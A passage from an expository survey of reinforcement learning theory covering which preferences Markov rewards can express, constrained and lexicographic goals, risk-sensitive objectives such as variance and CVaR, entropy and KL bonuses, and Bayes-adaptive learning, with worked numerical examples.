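The theorem concerns finite histories, but many agents run indefinitely. Bowling and colleagues therefore count one policy as at least as good as another if, from some step onwards, its lottery over histories is always at least as good. This also covers tasks without discounting. For example, a policy that earns an average reward of 2 per step will eventually overtake one that earns an average of 1, however badly it starts. This definition does not rank two policies that keep overtaking each other.

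### Recovering a reward from a designer's judgements

Suppose the designer of a delivery robot cares about two kinds of step, a delivery and a collision. The unit of utility is arbitrary, so one delivery can have a reward of 1. Three judgements then determine the rest.

| The designer's judgement | Equation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One delivery is as good as a 5/8 chance of two deliveries and a 3/8 chance of nothing | 1 = 5/8 × (1 + γ(delivery)) | γ(delivery) = 0.6 |
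| A 1/3 chance of a delivery and a 2/3 chance of a collision is as good as nothing | 1/3 + 2/3 × r(collision) = 0 | r(collision) = −0.5 |
| A collision followed by a delivery is as good as nothing | −0.5 + γ(collision) × 1 = 0 | γ(collision) = 0.5 |

These numbers determine the utility of every finite history. Two deliveries followed by a collision have a utility of 1 + 0.6 × (1 + 0.6 × −0.5) = 1.42. A collision followed by two deliveries has a utility of −0.5 + 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.3.

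The designer can also use these numbers to test whether their preferences satisfy the axioms. A delivery followed by a collision and another delivery has a utility of 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 1, so the designer should consider this history exactly as good as a single delivery. If they don't, their preferences violate the axioms, and no Markov reward and discount will fit all of their judgements.

Bowling and colleagues turn this method into an algorithm. For each kind of step t, it finds the utilities of t and of t taken twice by searching for equally good gambles. It then sets r(t) = u(t) and γ(t) = u(t·t)/u(t) − 1. The work grows only slightly faster than the number of kinds of step, even though the number of histories is unlimited. The formula for γ(t) fails when u(t) is 0, as it is for every step in the first section's corridor except the one into the goal. A designer can avoid this by putting t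 in front of a history whose utility is not 0, as in the third judgement.

### Tasks that no Markov reward captures

A designer might start from the behaviour they want instead of comparing histories. If they want one particular policy that picks a fixed action in each state, a Markov reward for it always exists. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh use a reward of 1 for the policy's action and −1 for any other. This makes the reward hypothesis true but almost trivial, because the designer has to know the right action in every state before writing the reward.

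In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Dabney and colleagues considered richer types of task, such as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of histories of a fixed length. They proved that each type includes tasks that no Markov reward captures.

In the first kind, the designer distinguishes policies that differ only in places the agent never reaches. Suppose a robot starts in the kitchen. The designer accepts the policy "stay in the kitchen, and turn left if you are in the hall", but rejects the same policy with "right" instead of "left". Neither policy takes the robot into the hall, so both produce the same history and the same return. The designer's preference violates Bowling and colleagues' assumption that a policy's value depends only on the histories it produces. This is a weak objection to rewards, because a designer who worries that someone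 might carry the robot into the hall can include that possibility in the environment, and the two policies will then produce different histories.

The second kind is more serious. Suppose a robot alternates between two rooms whatever it does, and has two actions, 1 and 2. The designer accepts a policy only if it uses different actions in the two rooms. The policies (1, 2) and (2, 1) are therefore acceptable, while (1, 1) and (2, 2) are not. With a Markov reward, the value of each policy is one number for its action in the first room plus another for its action in the second. Adding these up gives

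V(1, 2) + V(2, 1) = V(1, 1) + V(2, 2)

because both sides contain the same four numbers. The two acceptable policies therefore cannot both be better than the two others. Here the designer's preferences violate temporal γ-indifference, since the better action in the second room depends on what the robot did in the first.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) shows that a set of policies can be exactly the optimal ones under some Markov reward only if it consists of all the policies that choose from a list of allowed actions in each state. No Markov reward captures the task "always go in the same direction", because if going left everywhere and going right everywhere are both optimal, then so is any policy that mixes the two. By the same rule, no Markov reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy.

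Markov rewards can express more tasks if acceptable policies need not be equally good. Suppose the designer of the two-room robot rejects only (2, 2). Any Markov reward that makes the other three policies optimal also makes (2, 2) optimal. But a reward of 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 2 ranks all three above (2, 2), which may be enough for the designer. Abel and colleagues give algorithms that determine in polynomial time whether a suitable reward exists for a given task and environment, and construct one if it does.

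Adding memory to the state solves the two-room problem. If the state includes the robot's previous action, the reward can be 1 whenever the robot changes its action. A reward machine does this more systematically, with a small set of internal states that track progress and determine which rewards apply. Bowling and colleagues also allow the designer to observe more than the agent does and to base the reward on those observations. These remedies work when the preference depends on something the state left out, but not when the preference violates the original four axioms.

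Another solution is to use several rewards. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) proves that any set of deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases, can be characterised by some set of Markov rewards. In the two-room task, for instance, one reward could count uses of action 1 and another uses of action 2, and a policy would be acceptable if it earned some of each.

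### Constraints

Designers often want an agent to optimise one measure while keeping another within a limit. Suppose a delivery firm wants to maximise its expected profit, r₁, as long as the expected energy left over from its budget, r₂, is at least 0. It can run its vans in three ways, X, Y and Z.

| Option | Expected r₁ | Expected r₂ | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | −1 | No |
| Y | 0 | 0 | Yes |
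| Z | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Even chance of X or Z | 5 | 0 | Yes |
| Even chance of Y or Z | 0 | 0.5 | Yes |

The firm's preferences violate independence. It prefers Y to X because X exceeds the energy budget. But it prefers an equal mixture of X and Z to an equal mixture of Y and Z, because both mixtures are within the budget and the one with X earns more.

The preferences among these options also violate continuity. The even chance of X or Z is better than Y, and Y is better than X, so continuity requires some mixture of the even chance with X to be exactly as good as Y. No mixture is, because adding any more chance of X breaks the limit and makes the mixture worse than Y, while adding none leaves it better than Y.

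A penalty for using energy does not reproduce the constraint. If the firm maximises r₁ + 5r₂ instead, then X, Z and an even coin toss between them are all worth 5. The coin toss is now one of the best options, but so is always choosing X, which breaks the limit. With a smaller penalty X is the only best option, and with a larger one Z is. No single reward can make the coin toss better than both X and Z, because its expected reward is always halfway between theirs.

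The constrained firm can also change its mind, like the people with Allais's preferences in the previous section. Suppose a coin toss either commits it to Z or lets it choose between X and Y. Before the toss, its best plan is to choose X if it gets the choice. But if it gets the choice and applies the limit again, it must choose Y. A firm that applies the limit only once, to its whole policy, avoids this problem.

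Bowling and colleagues conclude that constrained goals fall outside their definition of goals and purposes. This is consistent with their theorem, but a designer who must keep average emissions under a legal limit, for example, has a clear aim that no Markov reward fully expresses. The designer can use the theorem only to identify which axioms that aim violates.

### Strict priorities

A designer might also want one objective to take absolute priority over another. One example is the dispatcher from earlier sections who would accept no added risk, however small, of losing a donor organ. These preferences are called lexicographic because they work like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same.

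Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that without continuity, the other three axioms still lead to an expected utility, but the utility is a list of numbers that the agent compares in order. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) extends this result to sequences of steps and identifies a case in which two numbers are enough. Its Safety First axiom requires that any chance of a particular disaster be worse than any lottery without it. The disaster then has utility (−1, 0), and a safe outcome has utility (0, u), where u is an ordinary utility.

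Suppose a slow route always delivers the organ safely, with an ordinary utility of 0.2. A fast route has a utility of 1 but loses the organ one time in a million. The expected utilities are (0, 0.2) for the slow route and (−0.000001, 0.999999) for the fast one. The slow route is better on the first number, so the second does not matter. A single reward could produce the same choice if losing the organ had a utility of −800,000, but that penalty would be too small if the risk were one in a billion, and any finite penalty is too small for some low enough risk.

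With memorylessness, the recursion keeps its familiar form, except that the reward is a list of numbers and the discount is a matrix. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that these problems, like MDPs, always have a policy that is optimal from every starting state, depends only on the current state and does not randomise. Constrained problems can lack such a policy, as in the example of the firm's coin toss. The proof assumes that every number in the list is discounted, so the theorem as stated does not cover the Safety First utility, in which the probability of disaster is not discounted.

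Strict priorities can also be impractical because almost every action may affect the top priority. Almost everything a delivery van does slightly changes the probability of an accident, so an agent that put safety strictly first would rarely consider anything else. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that goals with no possible trade-off may be uncommon, and that a single reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed.

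### Is the reward hypothesis settled?

Bowling and colleagues consider the reward hypothesis conditionally settled, because they have identified exactly which preferences a Markov reward can represent. They add that experiments in which people violate the axioms don't refute the hypothesis, since people may pursue their goals badly. This reply works well when people make mistakes, but less well for Allais's choices, which some people defend even after reflection.

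*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) is more critical. It counts the reward hypothesis among three assumptions that should be reconsidered, along with the field's focus on environments rather than agents and its view of learning as finding a solution rather than continually adapting. The paper recommends abandoning the other two but keeping the reward hypothesis with its limits made explicit. One of its objections concerns completeness. A reward function has to put a walk on the beach and a breakfast on the same scale, and some philosophers doubt that values such as happiness and justice are comparable at all. A designer who cannot compare two outcomes will still rank them by writing down rewards, perhaps without noticing.

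There is no obvious replacement for Markov rewards. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying an objective by which rankings of policies each can express. Reward machines, long-run average rewards and formulas in temporal logic, for example, can each express some task that the other two cannot. The most expressive methods can represent everything that the less expressive ones beneath them can, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of these is practical to optimise in general. Markov rewards remain attractive because the Bellman equation applies to them directly.

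In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) treat reward as a notation. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, just as a utility of 7 means nothing without a scale. In their view, the meaning of a reward function is the preference between policies that it produces once we have chosen how to add up and discount the rewards. Two different reward functions can therefore express the same goal.

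Reward shaping adds intermediate rewards to speed up learning. For example, a runner who wants to finish a marathon in under four hours might also reward themselves for each improvement on the previous day's time. If slowing down carries no penalty, the runner can collect this reward forever by alternately slowing down and speeding up. Andrew Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 how to avoid this by making the extra reward γφ(s′) − φ(s), where γ is the discount factor, φ is a potential function, s is the old state and s′ is the new one. In a task that never ends, with γ below 1 and φ bounded, the discounted extra rewards cancel in pairs and leave only −φ(first state). Every policy's return from a given starting state therefore changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same, but the agent may learn faster.

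## Why use expected return and not another feature of the return?

The standard model ranks policies by their expected return. A designer could instead use another feature of the return distribution, such as its variance, its worst tenth or the chance of reaching a target.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms require an agent to maximise expected return only if the return is a utility in their sense, and many rewards are just amounts of money or points in a game. Researchers usually maximise expected return anyway, largely because it is much easier to work with.

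### Why the mean is convenient

The expectation of a sum of rewards is the sum of their expectations, even when the rewards depend on each other. Averaging in two stages, first over what follows each possible next state and then over the next states, gives the same result as averaging over everything at once. Together, these facts let us write a state's value as the immediate reward plus the expected value of the next state, which is the Bellman equation.

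Rosas, Hyland and Polani (2026), in *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making*, give three general conditions for a Bellman recurrence. Some summary of the history must be enough to predict the next state, the return must split into a part for this step and a part for the rest, and the rule for combining uncertain returns must be compatible with both. Expectation meets the last condition, as do a few other rules.

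The Bellman equation also explains why an agent in a finite MDP needs neither memory nor randomness. A better plan from the next state onwards improves the whole plan, so the same continuation is best after every history that leads to that state. Randomising can't help, because an average of action values is never greater than the largest of them. So with 10 states and 2 actions, the agent only has to choose one action for each state, even though there are about 5 trillion possible sequences of states and actions by the tenth decision.

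An average is also easy to estimate from experience. Q-learning, for instance, doesn't need the transition probabilities. After taking action a in state s, the agent sees a reward r and a next state s′, and moves its estimate Q(s, a) a small step η (eta) towards what it saw:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − η) Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

Likely next states affect the estimate of expected return more often than unlikely ones, so the agent can average over them without storing a record. Other features of the return can need far more data. For example, only about ten of 1,000 complete runs will have returns in the worst 1 per cent, which gives the agent little data about that range.

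### Penalising variance

Suppose a fair coin toss determines whether an agent's first reward is 0 or 1, and the agent then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. It tries to maximize the mean return minus λ times the variance.

| Policy | Return if the first reward is 0 | Return if it is 1 | Mean | Variance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always take 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 1.5 − 0.25λ |
| Take the opposite of the first reward | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

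When λ is above 2, the agent scores higher by taking the opposite of its first reward, but it can do this only if it remembers that reward. Without memory, it can do no better than always taking 1, because randomising would lower the mean without lowering the variance.

Planning backwards fails here because both options at the second step are certain. Neither has any variance, so the planner picks 1 in every case. An agent that has just received a 1 would also pick 1 if it reapplied its objective at that point, abandoning the plan it preferred before the coin toss.

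The preferred plan is strange because it never earns more than always taking 1, and half the time it earns less. The agent gives up a reward only to make its returns more alike. Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011), in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, accept that the objective sometimes leads to counterintuitive policies, though it remains important in finance. They also prove that maximising the mean under a limit on the variance is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

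There is a partial remedy. The variance is the smallest average squared distance between the return G and any fixed number y, so the objective equals the highest value, over all y, of

E[ G − λ(G − y)² ].

For a fixed y, this is the expectation of a function of the return, so an agent that remembers its accumulated reward can maximise it by dynamic programming. *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (Xia and Yu, 2025) alternates between finding the best policy for the current y and resetting y to that policy's mean return. The paper also proves that some optimal policy is deterministic, although that policy may depend on the history.

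Their algorithm can stop at a policy that is only locally best. In the coin example with λ = 3, if the first guess is y = 1.5, the best policy is always to take 1. This policy has a mean of 1.5, so the guess doesn't change and the algorithm stops with a score of 0.75. Starting from y = 1 leads to the better policy, with a score of 1. Xia and Yu give a condition that rules out such local optima, and show that the standard problem of choosing investments over several periods satisfies it.

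### Which objectives need no memory?

In *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023) examine which features of the return dynamic programming can optimise exactly in tasks with a fixed number of steps and no discounting. Their planner works backwards from the last step and, in each state, keeps the action whose distribution of future returns scores highest on the feature being optimised. Because it tracks whole distributions rather than single numbers, it has as much information as any planner of this kind could have.

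Suppose this method must find the best policy in every MDP, and the objective must change only slightly when the distribution does. Marthe and colleagues prove that the objective then has to rank distributions in the same way as the mean or an exponential utility, which is

(1/κ) log E[exp(κG)]

for some number κ (kappa) other than 0. A negative κ makes the agent avoid risk and a positive one makes it seek risk. As κ approaches 0 the score approaches the mean, and for small κ it is roughly the mean plus κ/2 times the variance.

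The proof starts from two properties that any such objective must have. The first is independence, because the best action in one state must not depend on what might have happened in another. The second is that adding the same amount c to every return must not reverse a preference, because the planner ignores what the agent has already earned. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, independence and continuity together make the objective an expected utility, E[f(G)]. The second property then requires f(x + c) and f(x) to rank lotteries in the same way, so f(x + c) = a f(x) + b, where a and b depend on c. Only straight lines and exponentials satisfy this for every c.

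With κ = −2, for example, an even chance of 0 or 1 is worth 0.283, so the agent prefers a certain 0.4, however much it has already collected. With Bernoulli's logarithm of wealth, preferences depend on wealth, so a rich person accepts some gambles that a poorer person refuses. An agent with this logarithmic utility whose rewards are its earnings therefore has to keep track of its wealth.

An exponential utility can also be rewritten as a discounted sum. For κ = −2, maximising the score is the same as maximising the expectation of u = 1 − exp(−2G). If the first reward is r and the later rewards add up to G′, then

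u = (1 − e^(−2r)) + e^(−2r) (1 − e^(−2G′)).

So the first step has a reward of 1 − e^(−2r) and a discount of e^(−2r), which is the form in the Markov reward theorem from the previous section.

The result of Marthe and colleagues concerns finding the best policy, not evaluating a given one. A planner can calculate the variance of a fixed policy's return step by step if it also tracks the mean. The theorem doesn't cover quantiles such as the median, which can jump when the distribution changes slightly, but they fail anyway because they violate independence. Under discounting, exponential utilities fail too, because the agent's attitude to a gamble depends on the size of the stakes, and discounting shrinks them. The agent can still plan by changing κ at every step, but its best action may then depend on the time as well as the state.

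Distributional reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns the whole distribution of returns, therefore doesn't by itself let the agent optimise any additional objectives exactly. Marthe and colleagues note that it often works well in practice for other reasons, such as more stable learning. Some agents that choose actions by a distorted average even achieve a higher expected return, perhaps because they explore differently.

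### Adding past rewards to the state

If the best action depends on what the agent has already earned, a designer can add this amount to the state. In *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) call it the stock, which without discounting is a starting amount plus all rewards so far. They prove that adding the stock to the state is enough to optimise any expected utility of the return in undiscounted tasks of limited length.

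The designer can convert the utility into rewards for an ordinary planner. If the stock rises from c to c + r, the new reward is f(c + r) − f(c), the utility added by the step. The previous section used the same construction for utilities over histories, where calculating each reward might require remembering the complete history, but here it is enough to remember the current stock c.

Suppose a robot should collect exactly three apples. The designer sets the starting stock to −3, counts each apple as 1 and uses f(x) = −|x|. Each of the first three apples brings a reward of 1, and any further apple brings −1, so the robot stops at three. With a starting stock of −2, it stops at two. A single policy can cover both tasks because the stock is part of the state. Ávila Pires and colleagues trained one agent this way to reach different target scores in the video game Pong.

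With discounting, the stock has to grow by a factor of 1/γ at every step so that past rewards stay on the same scale as future ones, and the objective must rank returns the same way after they are all multiplied by γ. In tasks that never end, a discontinuous objective can also cause a problem. Suppose an agent wants to maximise the probability that its return is above 0, and can either take a reward of 1 and stop, or wait. Waiting one step and then taking the reward still gives a positive return, so at every step waiting seems as good as acting. A planner that breaks ties in favour of waiting produces an agent that waits forever and gets nothing. An agent that maximises expected discounted return would act at once, because each delay shrinks the discounted reward.

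By tracking whole return distributions as well as the stock, distributional dynamic programming can optimise some objectives that are not expected utilities. For example, in tasks of limited length without discounting, it can optimise an objective that scores a policy 1 if its return is certain not to be negative, and 0 otherwise. Under this objective, a one-in-a-million chance of a loss is as bad as a guaranteed loss. This violates the continuity axiom, and no choice of rewards reproduces it.

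Tracking the stock makes the state space larger. If each of 100 steps gives a reward of 0 or 1, the stock can take up to 101 values, and the agent may need a different action for each combination of state and stock. With arbitrary rewards, the stock is a continuous number. Often the agent can remember less than the full stock. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, 2026) shows how to find the smallest memory that a set of preferences requires. Two histories can share a memory if they end in the same state, are equally good under every plan for the future, and this remains true whenever the same next step follows both. For example, an agent that only wants at least three apples never has to count beyond three.

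### Guarding against the worst returns

Banks and their regulators often measure risk with conditional value at risk (CVaR), the mean of the worst fraction α of outcomes (the worst half when α = 0.5). CVaR has the form of Buchak's risk-weighted utility, with a risk function that stays at 0 up to 1 − α and then rises linearly to 1. Like her theory, it violates independence and can lead an agent to abandon its plans.

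Suppose a delivery van has a one-in-four chance of breaking down and earning nothing. If it doesn't break down, the firm can choose a safe contract that pays 2, or a risky one that pays 1 with probability 1/3 and 10 with probability 2/3. The firm judges each contract by the worst half of its outcomes.

| | Safe contract | Risky contract |
|---|---|---|
| Before the firm knows whether the van will break down | (0 + 2) / 2 = 1 | (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.5 |
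| Once the van has not broken down | 2 | 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 10 = 4 |

The firm plans to take the safe contract, but if the van runs well and the firm applies its rule again, it takes the risky one.

The stock helps here too, because CVaR equals the highest value, over all thresholds b, of

b − (1/α) E[max(b − G, 0)].

For a fixed b, the objective is again an expected utility of the return, so a planner can solve the problem for many values of b and keep the best. In the example the best threshold is 2, so only earnings below 2 count against a policy. If the van runs well, the safe contract has no shortfall but the risky one may, so the firm keeps to its plan. It does this by keeping the threshold it chose at the start, much like the resolute agents in an earlier section.

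Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that this search can come as close to the best CVaR as one likes, but the designer still has to decide which range of thresholds to search. The stock can also take any value, so tracking it takes a lot of computation. Researchers therefore tried tracking the relevant share of outcomes, which always lies between 0 and 1. In the example, the breakdown accounts for half of the worst half of outcomes. If the van runs well, the firm should look only at the worst third of the remaining outcomes, where the safe contract pays 2 and the risky one pays 1.

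This approach works when the policy and the shares are consistent with each other. But the right share in one branch depends on the returns in the other branches, and therefore on the policy. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that a popular algorithm of this type can return a suboptimal policy, contrary to earlier claims. A similar method works for value at risk, which is the return at the edge of the tail rather than the average within it.

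Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, trace the failure to shares that no single reweighting of complete histories can reproduce. The algorithm then overestimates a policy's CVaR. They also construct an MDP in which no single policy of this kind is optimal for every starting α, and recommend training a separate policy for each level of risk that matters. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) proposes another option, which is to approximate CVaR with exponential utilities that dynamic programming can handle.

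### The entropy bonus

Many practical algorithms change the objective differently, by rewarding the agent for keeping its actions random. They use a softmax policy, which chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the action's value and β controls how strongly the agent favours better actions. Designers use such policies to encourage exploration and make learning smoother and more robust.

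A softmax policy maximises the average action value plus 1/β times the policy's entropy, −Σ π(a) log π(a), which measures its randomness. Suppose two actions have values of 1 and 0, and β = 1. The policy then chooses the better action with probability e/(e + 1) = 0.731. Its average action value is 0.731 and its entropy is 0.582, so the total is 1.313. This total is called the soft value, and it always equals (1/β) log Σ exp(βQ). The soft Bellman equation replaces the maximum in the ordinary Bellman equation with the soft value.

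The soft value of 1.313 is higher than the value of either action, which violates independence. If the agent prefers the first action to the second, independence requires it to prefer the first action to any mixture of the two. But the agent values its own 73–27 mixture more than taking the first action for certain. If a machine picked between the actions with the same odds, the result would be worth only 0.731 under the standard theory.

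The entropy bonus can change what an agent pursues as well as how it explores. Suppose one room gives a reward of 2 and has a single button, while another gives no reward and has ten buttons that all do the same thing. With β = 1, the second room has a soft value of log 10, or about 2.30, so the agent prefers it. A larger β gives the bonus less weight. In any finite MDP with discounting, raising β never lowers the optimal softmax policy's expected return, not counting the bonus, and that return approaches the best possible one as β grows.

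Developers often train language models with a related objective, the expected reward minus 1/β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The divergence measures how far the new policy has moved from a reference policy π₀, usually the model before this training. The best policy chooses action a with probability proportional to π₀(a) exp(βQ(a)). Suppose the reference model gives a good answer with probability 0.1 and a bad one with probability 0.9, and their rewards are 1 and 0. The probability of the good answer rises to 0.232 with β = 1 and to 0.943 with β = 5.

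This objective also violates independence, but here the agent's mixture is worth less than its average reward. With β = 1, the average reward is 0.232 and the penalty is 0.073, so the mixture is worth 0.159. A model that optimises the objective perfectly would still give the bad answer most of the time, so it would not be maximising expected reward alone.

### Pitis's distinction between chance and choice

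*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) tries to reconcile the entropy bonus with expected utility theory by separating two kinds of randomness. When the environment determines the next state, the outcome is imposed on the agent, and the independence axiom applies. When the agent picks an action, it has options and could still change its mind. Pitis therefore requires independence only for lotteries over deterministic plans, where all the randomness comes from outside the agent. On this account, the entropy bonus is the extra value of being able to choose.

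Under a softmax policy without an entropy bonus, adding a worse action lowers the agent's value, which is odd because it treats having another option as harmful. An agent with one action worth 1 has a value of 1. Adding an action worth 0 lowers the average to 0.731. With the bonus, the value rises to 1.313 instead.

Allowing a bonus doesn't determine its size. For this, Pitis adds several axioms about choice:

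- Policy IIA (independence of irrelevant alternatives) requires the ratio of two actions' probabilities to depend only on the difference between their values.
- Value IIA requires an action's probability to depend only on how much value the agent would lose if that action were removed.
- Monotonicity requires better actions to have higher probabilities, and requires that improving an action never lower the value of the choice.

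Policy IIA and monotonicity lead to the softmax policy. With three actions, the probability ratio of the first to the third equals the ratio of the first to the second times the ratio of the second to the third. Differences in value add while these ratios multiply, and only an exponential turns sums into products. The argument fails with only two actions, so the theorem requires at least three.

The formula for the bonus comes from Value IIA. The order in which one adds actions to a menu can't affect its final value, and Pitis proves that removing an action with probability p must then lower the menu's value by −(1/β) log(1 − p). In the two-action example, which satisfies the same formula, removing the worse action lowers the value by −log 0.731 = 0.313, to 1. Removing the better one lowers it by −log 0.269 = 1.313, to 0.

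The argument depends mostly on Value IIA, as Pitis acknowledges. Without it, an agent could follow a softmax policy and still value each choice at the plain average, with no bonus. If several actions are equally good, removing one leaves the plain average unchanged, but that action's probability is 1/2 in a menu of two and 1/10 in a menu of ten. The same loss would then go with different probabilities, which Value IIA does not allow.

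It is hard to see why a rational agent should accept this axiom. In the room with ten identical buttons, removing one takes away no real option, but the axiom counts the removal as a loss because the agent would have pressed that button one time in ten. Pitis assumes that choice is valuable and agrees that the axioms don't explain why. The theorem also assumes that the Bellman equation still holds when the agent's later choices are random, which does not follow from the axioms about deterministic plans.

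Near-duplicates are also a problem for Policy IIA. Pitis imagines a language model choosing between eleven equally good responses, ten of which are paraphrases of each other. A softmax policy gives the paraphrases a combined probability of 91 per cent. One solution is to group similar actions and choose between the groups first. A KL penalty can also help, because equally good responses keep the relative probabilities they had under the reference model. This only works if the reference model already divides its probability sensibly.

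The axioms also don't determine β. Doubling every reward and halving β gives the same policy, so we can infer only the product of β and the scale of the rewards from the agent's choices. A designer who uses an entropy bonus must therefore decide how much reward to give up for more randomness, whereas one who maximises expected return doesn't have to.

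## How does a Bayes-optimal agent learn and act?

To maximise the Bayesian objective J(π, ξ) from the first section, an agent could score every policy in every candidate environment and average each policy's scores, weighted by the prior ξ. It can also merge the candidates into one known environment and plan there.

### One environment in place of many

The merged environment is called the mixture environment. After a history h and an action a, it produces the next observation and reward, together written e, with probability

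ξ(e | h, a) = Σ w(μ | h) μ(e | h, a).

The sum runs over the candidates μ. The weight w(μ | h) is the posterior probability of μ after h.

The slot machine from the first section pays out on either 3/4 or 1/4 of plays, with equal prior probability. Under the mixture, the first play pays out with probability 0.5. After a payout, the posterior probability of the good machine is 0.75, so the next play pays out with probability 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625. The probability of two payouts in a row is therefore 0.5 × 0.625 = 0.3125, compared with 0.25 for a machine with a fixed rate of 1/2. Each payout makes the next one more likely under the mixture, and the agent can learn from this dependence.

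The figure of 0.3125 is also the average of 9/16 and 1/16, the probabilities of two payouts on the good machine and the bad one. The same holds for any history: its probability in the mixture is the prior-weighted average of its probabilities in the candidates. It follows in two lines that a policy's value in the mixture is the prior-weighted average of its values in the candidates:

J(π, mixture) = Σₕ [ Σ ξ(μ) P(h | π, μ) ] G(h)

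= Σ ξ(μ) [ Σₕ P(h | π, μ) G(h) ] = Σ ξ(μ) J(π, μ).

The proof only swaps the order of two sums, which is valid if returns are bounded. The best policy in the mixture is therefore the Bayes-optimal policy, and learning in an unknown environment becomes planning in a known one. The candidate environments need not be MDPs and could even be all computable environments, as for the theoretical agent AIXI, which a later section discusses.

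Free information never lowers the agent's expected return, because each policy's value is linear in the prior. In the first section, the agent had two plays and could also use an old machine that pays on half of its plays. Let p be the probability that the new machine is good. Playing the old machine twice is worth 1, playing the new one twice is worth 0.5 + p, and trying the new one before deciding is worth 0.6875 + 0.75p. The agent chooses the policy with the highest value, which at p = 0.5 is 1.0625, the figure given earlier. If the agent could first watch a stranger play the new machine once, p would move from 0.5 to 0.75 or 0.25 with equal probability. The best values there are 1.25 and 1, which average 1.125. Plotted against p, the policies' values are straight lines. The highest of several straight lines can only bend upwards, so spreading the agent's beliefs around p never lowers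 the average best value.

### The belief as part of the state

If the candidates are MDPs, the agent doesn't have to remember its whole history. It can add its posterior, often called its belief and written b, to the state s. The result is a larger MDP called the Bayes-adaptive MDP. Its states are pairs (s, b), known as hyper-states, and its Bellman equation, as Hau and Abate (2026) write it in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, is in essence

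V(s, b) = max over actions a of Σ P_b(s′ | s, a) [ r(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′, b′) ]

where P_b(s′ | s, a) is the probability of reaching s′, averaged over the candidates according to b, and b′ is the belief after the agent has seen that step. The belief b′ involves no further chance, because Bayes's rule determines it from b and the step. The difference from the ordinary Bellman equation is that the belief moves along with the state, so the plan takes account of what the agent will know later.

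The Bayes-optimal policy depends only on the hyper-state, which combines the current state and the posterior, as *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Deep, Sparse Sampling* (2019) points out. Each new posterior depends only on the previous one and the latest step. Two histories that end in the same state with the same posterior therefore give the same predictions for the next step, the same posterior after that step, and so on. Any rewards already collected add the same amount to every option, so the same plan is best after both histories.

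A belief assigns probabilities to entire tables of transition probabilities, but with the standard prior, the Dirichlet distribution, the agent can store it as counts. For every state and action, the agent keeps one positive number αᵢ for each possible next state i. It predicts state i with probability αᵢ divided by the sum of these counts, and adds 1 to αᵢ when that state occurs. For example, a robot that steps forward on an icy floor might advance, stay put or slide back. It starts with a count of 1 for each outcome. After advancing six times and staying put once, its counts are 7, 2 and 1, so it predicts that its next step will move it forward with probability 0.7. If there are only two outcomes, the distribution is called a Beta distribution, and starting counts of 1 and 1 make every success rate from 0 to 1 equally likely.

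The order of the observations doesn't matter, so unordered transition counts can replace the history, as *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* notes. Ten trials with two possible outcomes can produce 1,024 different sequences but only 11 different pairs of counts. Usually, each state-action pair has its own independent Dirichlet prior, so the robot learns nothing about one patch of floor from slipping on another. A prior that links the patches would let it generalise. The counts would still summarise the data, but turning them into predictions would take more work.

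For some tasks, the agent's state needs a third component that records progress through the task, much as a reward machine does. Hau and Abate's agents need this component for tasks such as reaching one place before another.

### From Bellman to Duff

Statisticians first studied this kind of learning as a choice between two slot machines, or between two arms of one machine, so they call these bandit problems. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (Jacko, 2019) traces the problem to a 1933 paper by William Thompson. According to Peter Whittle, the problem was so hard that someone in the Second World War suggested dropping it over Germany to waste enemy analysts' time. In 1956, Richard Bellman posed a version in which only one arm's payout rate is known, and proposed solving it backwards with what is now called the Bellman equation.

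Bellman and Robert Kalaba extended the approach beyond bandits in 1959. Duff and Barto, in *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems*, credit them with the idea of pairing the physical state with an "information pattern" that summarises what the agent has learned. Edward Silver's 1963 MIT doctoral thesis, *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities or Rewards*, took a Bayesian approach to MDPs. Martin's *Bayesian Decision Problems and Markov Chains* (1967) also began as an MIT thesis, and later researchers treated it as a main source for the theory. Michael Duff's thesis *Optimal learning* (2002) dealt with computational procedures for Bayes-adaptive MDPs. *Better Optimism By Bayes* (2014) still refers readers to Martin and Duff for the details.

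### Four pulls

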